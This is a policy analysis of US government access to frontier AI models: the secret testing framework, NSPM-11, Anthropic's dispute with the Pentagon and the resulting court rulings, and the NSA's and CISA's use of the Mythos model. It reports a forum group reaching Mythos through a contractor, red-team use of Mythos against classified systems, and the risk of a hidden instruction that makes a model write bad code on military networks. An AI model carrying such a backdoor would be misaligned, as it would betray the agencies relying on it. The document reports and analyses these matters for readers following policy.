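On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the White House went through the final version with companies the next day.

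*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some leaked details, drawing on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. Covered models are closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but according to this person the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit models that are almost ready to launch, and officials from various parts of the administration will review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

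Nolan also quoted an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If it also meant government employees, this would be the only publicly reported limit on which officials can access a submitted model. Detailed logs would also help, because they would show if an agency used a test copy for an operation. It is not public who would read the logs.

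Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that his agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cautioned that access could mean using a model through a company's service, running a version on government computers, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved, and his remarks didn't establish that the framework was fully working or that any company had submitted a model through it.

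Kosiba's wish is unsurprising for a spy agency, and the NSA can already download open-weight models. But the NSA's director also sets the threshold for covered models, and a lower threshold would give the government, and probably the NSA, more closed models before release. There is no evidence that the director has set it with this in mind, and outsiders cannot check because the threshold is classified.

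In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not released the framework. It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would allow companies to share models with foreign governments.

### The case against secrecy

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, argued that the framework exists to protect the public and so can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually objects to regulation, also criticized the secrecy. He told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's rules.

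The White House official who spoke to Axios replied that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything unclassified, and added that discussions with industry included "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On licensing, the administration answers that cooperation is voluntary. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent defended that approach the day after Trump signed the order, FedScoop reported.

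Publishing the test's exact threshold would let developers train a model to score just below it and would show hostile governments which abilities worry the NSA most. That is a good reason to keep the test secret, but not the whole framework. A rule that only testers may use a submitted model, or that an agency must delete it after 30 days, would be of little use to an attacker. In the reply, the official gave no security reason for withholding such rules.

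Companies may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Defense One reported in June that the order forbade agencies to impose licensing, but the order states only that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, which leaves export controls and other existing powers in place. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration used those powers to create one anyway. Its evidence is the action against Anthropic in June and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen its main rival lose two products.

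The Center, a left-leaning think tank, also warns that a president could secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. But the order doesn't require published reasons, so an administration could also favour a department whose head it likes or leave out one that it distrusts. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST, the standards body that houses CAISI, consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An excluded body could then at least argue that it qualifies.

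### The safeguards in NSPM-11

Critics of NSPM-11 mostly worry about what agencies may do once they have a model. The memorandum replaced one from President Biden, and with it a framework that banned certain uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum practices for managing risk. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent framework. It also points out that the new memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens.

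Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the same memorandum as a move towards restraint. The memorandum requires rigorous testing of AI systems and bars their use for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Klare and EPIC disagree partly because Klare compares it with Trump's deregulation of AI in 2025, while EPIC compares it with Biden's memorandum on national security AI. EPIC's comparison is more useful here, because Trump didn't revoke Biden's memorandum until NSPM-11 replaced it.

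The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since agencies were already forbidden to break the law. The hard cases involve surveillance that is arguably lawful, such as using a model to sift through data the government has bought. EPIC's point about citizens is also more a warning than proof of a change, because a memorandum can't take away noncitizens' legal protections, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow the law.

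In June, two former officials offered a milder assessment in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, especially in the principle that commanders remain responsible for how their people use AI. However, he doubts that others will trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum combines speed with safeguards, but notes that it doesn't settle whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use.

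The administration's defence is the accountability section of NSPM-11, which makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. At the August conference, Kosiba said that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of models complied with the law. But if models speed up the NSA's work as much as the agency hopes, those people will have far more to check. NSPM-11 also doesn't require anyone outside the executive branch to review how the agency uses models.

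### Which deadlines the government met

The order's main deadlines fell on 2 July and 1 August. Those in NSPM-11 fell mostly on 3 September and 3 October.

| Task | Lead | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives to protect civilian networks | CISA | 2 July | Met: directive on security updates issued on 10 June |
| Help with access to security tools and, where appropriate, models | CISA | 2 July | Unclear: promise of "platform access" in June |
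| Clearinghouse for flaws | Treasury | 2 July | Announced on 14 July, when it was already operating |
| Classified test and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Not verifiable from public information |
| Voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Met, according to the White House, but unpublished |
| Classified annex to NSPM-11 | Not specified | 3 September | Not verifiable from public information |
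| Faster buying of models for national security | Pentagon, intelligence director and departments with intelligence units | 3 October | No public report required |

CISA's directive, which came three weeks early, requires departments to repair their most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them put off minor ones (CISA 2026). Departments have to consider whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. In some cases, departments must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the fix. If hackers were already exploiting the flaw in Ferry, departments with Ferry on the open internet would have to act fast.

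This is sensible preparation for models finding more flaws, and CISA warns in its notice that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and an attack. But the actions it lists are for tracking and repairing systems, and none of them helps a department get a frontier model.

CISA may have handled access separately. Soon after the order, its acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency would offer "some specific artificial intelligence platform access" across the federal government by the end of that week, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He did not say which platform. It was probably not Mythos, since CISA itself was only just getting that model and many departments were still complaining that they had no access to it.

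It is harder to tell whether the Treasury met its deadline for forming the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws by then, so the Treasury could have formed it on time and announced it late. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle depended on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which was due to expire that September, and that it would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the law.

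The administration was reasonably punctual about patching and coordination. The public evidence on access to models consists of Andersen's promise and a framework that outsiders can't read.

### What Congress might change

Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The accord covers how companies control their models, so it does little to help a department that wants to use one.

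By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

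Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. In August, Trahan argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

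Any of the three would largely reverse the outcome of the May dispute, because Commerce would regain a leading role in evaluating models. The government would also have an explicit power to block a model. In June it had to stretch export controls to get much the same result. The NSA could presumably continue its classified tests, but its director would no longer be the only official who formally judges how dangerous a model is.

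These provisions concern whether a model is safe to release. They would not give CISA a right to use it, or stop the NSA from getting it first. The yearly defence and intelligence bills are a more direct way to set rules for the agencies that use the models. Nguyen wants Congress to use those bills to write NSPM-11's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and to fund independent evaluation.

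## How much say do the companies have?

Neither of the June documents lets the government force a company to hand over a model, so an agency that wants one still has to reach an agreement with its developer. The developer decides whether to take the agency as a customer and what the contract allows. It also usually keeps the model on its own servers or a cloud provider's, where it can block requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

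Suppose Veterans Affairs wants a strong model to check Ferry for flaws. The developer could refuse, or agree on the condition that the department attacks only its own systems. If the department sends Ferry's code to the developer's servers, filters there can stop the model from writing an exploit. If the department had its own copy of the model, those filters wouldn't apply, but the contract would still bind the department, and it would still need the developer for the next version.

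A company's filters can get in an agency's way even when the two have no dispute. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A public health agency presumably asks many questions about dangerous diseases that would look alarming if a stranger asked them.

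### By invitation or by application

Anthropic invited the first partners to Project Glasswing. Those it named included one large bank, JPMorgan Chase, as well as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software much of the world depends on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. It expected partners to look for flaws in their code, test finished programs and carry out penetration tests, and asked them to share what they learned.

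OpenAI's programme, which began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, let defenders apply directly. An individual could verify their identity online, and a company could request access for a whole team. OpenAI asked applicants for more evidence of genuine security work before giving them more permissive models.

| | Project Glasswing at its launch | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
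| Who gets in | Organisations that Anthropic chooses | Individuals and organisations that apply |
| What the company looks at | How many others rely on the organisation's software or services | Identity, and for stronger models evidence of defensive work |
| What users may do | Defensive security work | Defensive security work |
| What it rules out | Use for anything else | Stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission |

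Starting by invitation is safer, because the developer deals with only a few organisations, most of which have large security teams. It also favours organisations the developer already knows. A federal department writes little software that others use, so it does badly under Anthropic's criteria however many records it has to protect. OpenAI's approach of checking identities is fairer to a county water office, but an identity check reveals little about how someone will later use the model. The two companies have since moved closer together, as Anthropic now takes applications and OpenAI keeps its specialised hacking models for the Red tier of its Daybreak programme.

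Neither set of rules suits a spy agency. The NSA enters foreign ministries' servers without permission, so it needs a separate agreement, and the public rarely sees such agreements.

### The uninvited users

Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos failed almost at once. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. Members told Bloomberg that they wanted to play with new models and had not used this one for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

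The only evidence that the members meant no harm is their own word, but the way they got in is worrying either way. Anthropic had vetted its partners, and the group got in through a contractor. The group apparently kept using the model for two weeks, and the public learned of this from a journalist. Government agencies also employ many contractors, so adding an agency to the list in effect adds its contractors too.

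Hosting the model limited the damage because Anthropic could close the group's access. The NSA could not recall EternalBlue after the Shadow Brokers published it, and Anthropic could not have recalled its model if the group had copied the weights.

### "All lawful purposes"

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over terms of use, but not over hacking. Intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

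In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged drafts for three months.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

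Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on work unrelated to defence.

Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration removed Claude from a shared government AI service, and Veterans Affairs suspended its access. The nuclear weapons agency in the Department of Energy ordered Anthropic to stop work. Homeland Security's leaders told staff to set up firewalls to block the whole department, including CISA, from Anthropic's tools. None of these agencies had been part of the argument over autonomous weapons.

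### The reasons on each side

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

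The Pentagon's main reason was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, without asking a supplier. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

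In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The evidence for this was poor. Anthropic could not access a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and the government later argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

The Pentagon's case is stronger on real-time exceptions. Even an officer who doesn't have to call the company may not know whether searching a purchased database of phone locations counts as "mass surveillance", and may not have time to ask a lawyer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical software creates too much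 uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

That is a good reason to buy from somebody else, but it does not explain why a contractor that makes boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts, or why Veterans Affairs should have to stop using it. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a private company was trying to use a contract to settle a question about surveillance that would be better left to Congress. But Congress had not settled it, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could refuse to sell.

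OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said the agreement also ruled out using its models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to supply the models only through the cloud, with safety systems that it ran itself. Early in March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. The Pentagon did not call it a veto when OpenAI withheld its models from these agencies while selling them to the rest of the department.

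### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and challenges to their use go to different courts. The first lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, along with the wider orders, in a federal court in California. It challenged the use of the second, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, in the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

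Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the orders on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic announced Mythos. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused the sabotage law. She also found that Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security and four smaller civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut the company off on the president's orders.

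The timing of events badly weakened the government's case. Michael finished his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and it relied on its loss of trust in the company. Lin also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as long as it does so lawfully.

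The D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's ban while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

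On 25 September the court rejected both petitions by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, given the emails. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to the defence secretary's judgement about a new technology his department depends on, as courts often do in wartime.

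Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the ruling would give the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law, when Congress's wording describes a different sort of threat.

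The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and rehearings by the full court are rare. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

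### Did the Pentagon leave?

In March the Pentagon planned to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but it missed that deadline at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military had already moved Maven, its main system for sorting and analysing intelligence, to other models.

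According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a short Korean news report, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. 정 adds that removing Claude took longer than planned because it was built into so many systems. The Pentagon therefore seems to have met Michael's revised target or missed it by a few days.

Michael gave a sensible reason for the change that was unrelated to the quarrel. He said the Pentagon had relied on a single model for its classified work and would have been stuck if that model had fallen behind. He also said that soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. One official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home because it let him do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. He blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so his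 complaint is more about the Pentagon's platform than its choice of model.

It is unclear whether the departure includes the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon and had been using Mythos since April. The agency's reported contract with Anthropic bars it from using Anthropic's technology on Americans' data. If the report is right, part of the Pentagon accepted a limit much like one that Hegseth had called unacceptable. The NSA could accept this limit more easily than most agencies because it is supposed to spy on foreigners.

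The limit could still complicate foreign spying. If the NSA used Mythos to break into a foreign ministry's computers through Ferry, the files might include letters from Americans. The agency has legal procedures for handling such material, but a contract that bans any use of the model on Americans' data could require it to remove the letters before Mythos read them. The contract's wording isn't public, and it may well already address this.

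Anthropic would also struggle to know whether the NSA kept to the contract. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. It may be able to see more at the NSA. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. They might notice a breach, but secrecy rules would probably limit what they could tell their employer.

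### When the White House said no

The government has also stopped Anthropic from supplying customers the company wanted. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies and organisations, which would have more than doubled the programme. White House officials opposed the plan because they were worried about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many new users without slowing the government's own work with the model.

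The security concern was reasonable a week after the news about the forum users, since every new partner brings its own staff and contractors. The concern about computing power implies that Mythos is scarce and that the government has first claim on it. CISA and most civilian departments had no access at the time, so the users whose work might have slowed down were probably in the NSA and the few other agencies that already had the model.

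No rule required Anthropic to get permission in April, but it had good reason to avoid another fight with the administration. DiMolfetta reported that it expanded Glasswing in early June, after weeks of work with the government and others, and that the programme then reached more than 15 countries. The objection therefore seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month.

The export controls of 12 June were far more forceful. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wanted to keep foreign users out, but that Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

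Parts of the NSA were among the users who lost Mythos 5, and the agency told some of its analysts about the loss on Friday 19 June. A US official said the NSA's red teams, which had been attacking the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had the model because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. This explanation is second-hand, since the official gave it to The Economist's defence editor, who posted it online. Another person told DiMolfetta that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

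The NSA, which tests classified networks, lost a tool because of an order aimed at foreigners. Its red teams were using Mythos 5 through a programme for private companies, so they lost access when the programme did. The NSA might have kept the model if it had had a separate contract and its own copy. Its rank helped little in this case, since CISA could keep using its older Preview.

Kelley and DiMolfetta reported that the government began relaxing the controls on 26 June and was lifting the rest by 1 July. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the NSA's red teams got Mythos 5 back. They probably could have, because the export order was the stated reason they lost it, and the order was gone within three weeks. But the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products that summer and may have decided not to ask for it back.

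### Can a government stop a supplier from switching a model off?

NSPM-11 tells agencies to write contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling systems the military depends on. How far agencies can succeed depends mostly on where the model runs.

The rule is fairly easy to meet when an agency has its own copy of a model on computers that the supplier cannot reach. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic had delivered Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not change the model, shut it down or read what users typed. Anthropic also could not make small updates, because a new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version before use. Anthropic, which Hegseth expelled as a supplier, was therefore meeting the main demand of NSPM-11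 before Trump signed it.

Tests can still miss a hidden instruction, such as one that makes a model write bad code when it recognises a military network. A contract can forbid such an instruction, but the Pentagon would have to find it to enforce the ban. The government later used the risk of hidden instructions as an argument against Anthropic. The worry is fair, but it applies just as much to any large model, including OpenAI's and Google's, so it is a poor reason for singling out one company.

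When a model runs on the supplier's servers, the company can still cut off a military customer, even if the contract forbids it and makes the company pay for doing so. OpenAI's plan in March to run its own safety systems in the cloud left it with more continuing control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. An agency could demand a local copy instead, but it would need enough computing power to run the model, and the developer would have to hand over the weights of a powerful hacking tool. A developer could reasonably refuse to do that after the episode with the forum users.

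An agency with a local copy of a model still depends on the company for new versions. If the company stopped supplying them, the copy would keep working, but within months it could be much weaker than the models the agency's opponents use. For example, OpenAI's next generation of models broke into the British test network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do on every attempt. NSPM-11 tells agencies to buy from several companies, which probably protects them better than a local copy does.

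The rule also applies only to suppliers. In June, a Commerce Department order cut off the NSA's red teams' access to Mythos 5, and no promise from Anthropic could have prevented that.

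## What have agencies done with access, and what else do they need?

Much more is public about which agencies got the new models than about what they did with them. Reporters have described two uses in some detail: the NSA's tests of classified systems and CISA's audit of government code. Neither agency has published its results.

### The NSA's test of classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner mentioned it briefly at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on innovation and affordability, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), while arguing that developers should have to submit frontier models for testing before release. It isn't clear whether "our" meant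 the NSA's systems or the whole government's.

People on social media turned Warner's quotation in The Economist into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then wrote that it would be a mistake to read the remark literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on "very particular conditions" and on other tools used alongside Mythos. DiMolfetta reported that Joshi also passed on a correction from an unnamed US official, who said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was an authorised red-team exercise.

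On 23 June an official, possibly the same one, gave the Associated Press a fuller account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested highly sensitive systems together through Project Glasswing, and Mythos had found certain flaws within hours. This didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time, the official said.

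Warner's version differs from the official's as exploiting a flaw differs from finding one, or as taking over a server through Ferry differs from noticing the missing check. The official's version is more precise, and Warner was relaying a conversation, but the official had a reason to make the result sound less alarming. The correction also doesn't rule out that Mythos broke in. A red team's job is to break in, so calling the work an authorised exercise only shows that no outsider did it. The official said that finding the flaws quickly doesn't prove Mythos exploited them, but didn't say that it failed to.

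Mythos appears to have quickly found flaws in some classified systems when authorised testers used it. The model was probably Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 had been out for only two days when Warner spoke. Nobody has said publicly how many systems the testers examined, what access they started with, how serious the flaws were, how long a human team would have needed, or whether anyone has fixed them. The starting access matters a great deal because classified networks don't connect to the public internet, so a foreign hacker would first have to find a way in, while the testers may have begun inside. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) rightly calls the publicly verifiable part of the story "narrow".

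### CISA's audit of government code

In June, officials discussed having CISA use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks, Nextgov/FCW reported. On 6 July, Raphael Satter of Reuters described narrower work. Three people told him that CISA was scanning government source code repositories for bugs that spies or criminals could use. One of them attributed the scanning to CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across the government.

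Two of the three sources said the audit had already uncovered a large number of flaws. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had reviewed or how serious the flaws were. There is no public figure for how many the team confirmed or how many have been fixed. "A large number" is weak evidence of success because almost any scan of old code produces a long list, and the sources didn't say whether people had checked this one.

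The choice of target was sensible, though. Veterans Affairs can repair a hole that CISA finds in a program the department wrote, whereas CISA has to wait for Ferry's maker to fix one in Ferry.

No comparable results are public from the Treasury, the Department of Energy or the Pentagon. The closest is a plan from a task force at Army Cyber Command, which said in October that it had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made up of AI agents that would work as network analysts and in other roles (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

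### Offensive use

Almost nothing about offensive use of these models has been documented publicly, and no public account names a target, an operation or a result. The best evidence is a Financial Times report from June about the handful of Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays the report's claim that they were there to help the agency use the model for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only set up and adapt the model.

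Pentagon officials previewed a cyber strategy that emphasised offensive operations and AI, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). The strategy is not evidence that anyone has used a particular model to break into a system. But the lack of public information about operations doesn't show restraint, because the public would probably not hear of a successful intrusion with Mythos for many years. It learned of EternalBlue only after the NSA had lost it.

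The use the NSA discusses openly is much tamer. David Imbordino, its cybersecurity chief, said in September that the agency was looking at how AI could help analysts sort through intercepted messages and signals from radar and weapons, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Some of that sorting now takes days or weeks. Sorting doesn't require a model that can write exploits, so a version with its safeguards on might do most of it.

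### Chips for secret networks

An agency can have permission to use a model but nowhere to run it. Britain's testers used GPT-6.2 Astra to break into their test network, and needed only a couple of hundred dollars' worth of commercial computing. An intelligence agency can't simply rent the same machines for secret work, because its classified networks run in separate data centres with stricter security.

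In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to give the spy agencies the chips they need for the latest models, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Part of the money is for infrastructure to support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which needs a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the request, and in the meantime the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity. Even with all the money, the agencies would have faced a long wait, because Amazon and the other companies that run the classified cloud can't upgrade it as fast as their commercial data centres.

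The chip shortage affected which models the agencies could use. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed the superchip, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies on the classified cloud had trouble testing or using them. Anthropic's Mythos ran better on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Officials said that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA keep using Mythos to work around the shortage. That helps explain how the NSA, a Pentagon agency, came to depend on a supplier the Pentagon was expelling. The NSA also couldn't easily switch to OpenAI because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover it.

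Agencies could do some of the work on their unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centres, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. If an analyst asks a model on such a network how to get into a particular foreign server, the question reveals whom the agency is spying on.

### Approval for each network

The network's owners also have to approve the model. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several large technology companies, which increased the number of companies authorised to work on its classified networks. Even after a company is authorised, the Pentagon tests new versions of its models before using them, and the data centre needs the right chips to run them. An agency with a current contract may therefore have a model that is months old.

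Civilian departments mostly use commercial cloud services, and the main hurdle for these is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). It sets security requirements at several levels, depending on how much harm a breach could do. An assessor checks a service against the requirements, and other departments can reuse the results. Each department must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

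This system let the health department give its staff GPT-5.6 quickly, because the government had already cleared ChatGPT Enterprise. But an authorisation covers a particular service, so if a developer offers its hacking model separately, a department can't assume that the office product's clearance applies. The department may also want stronger protection for a service that handles source code and a list of unrepaired flaws, which are more useful to an intruder than most office documents.

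### CISA's missing staff

CISA had nearly 3,400 employees before the Trump administration's cuts and roughly 2,200 by November, according to Democratic Representative James Walkinshaw (*Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages*, Newsroom America, 2026). That is a loss of about 35%. In August, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported a slightly smaller loss of nearly 1,000 people. The difference is hard to settle because homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin could not tell a House committee in November how many fully onboarded employees CISA had.

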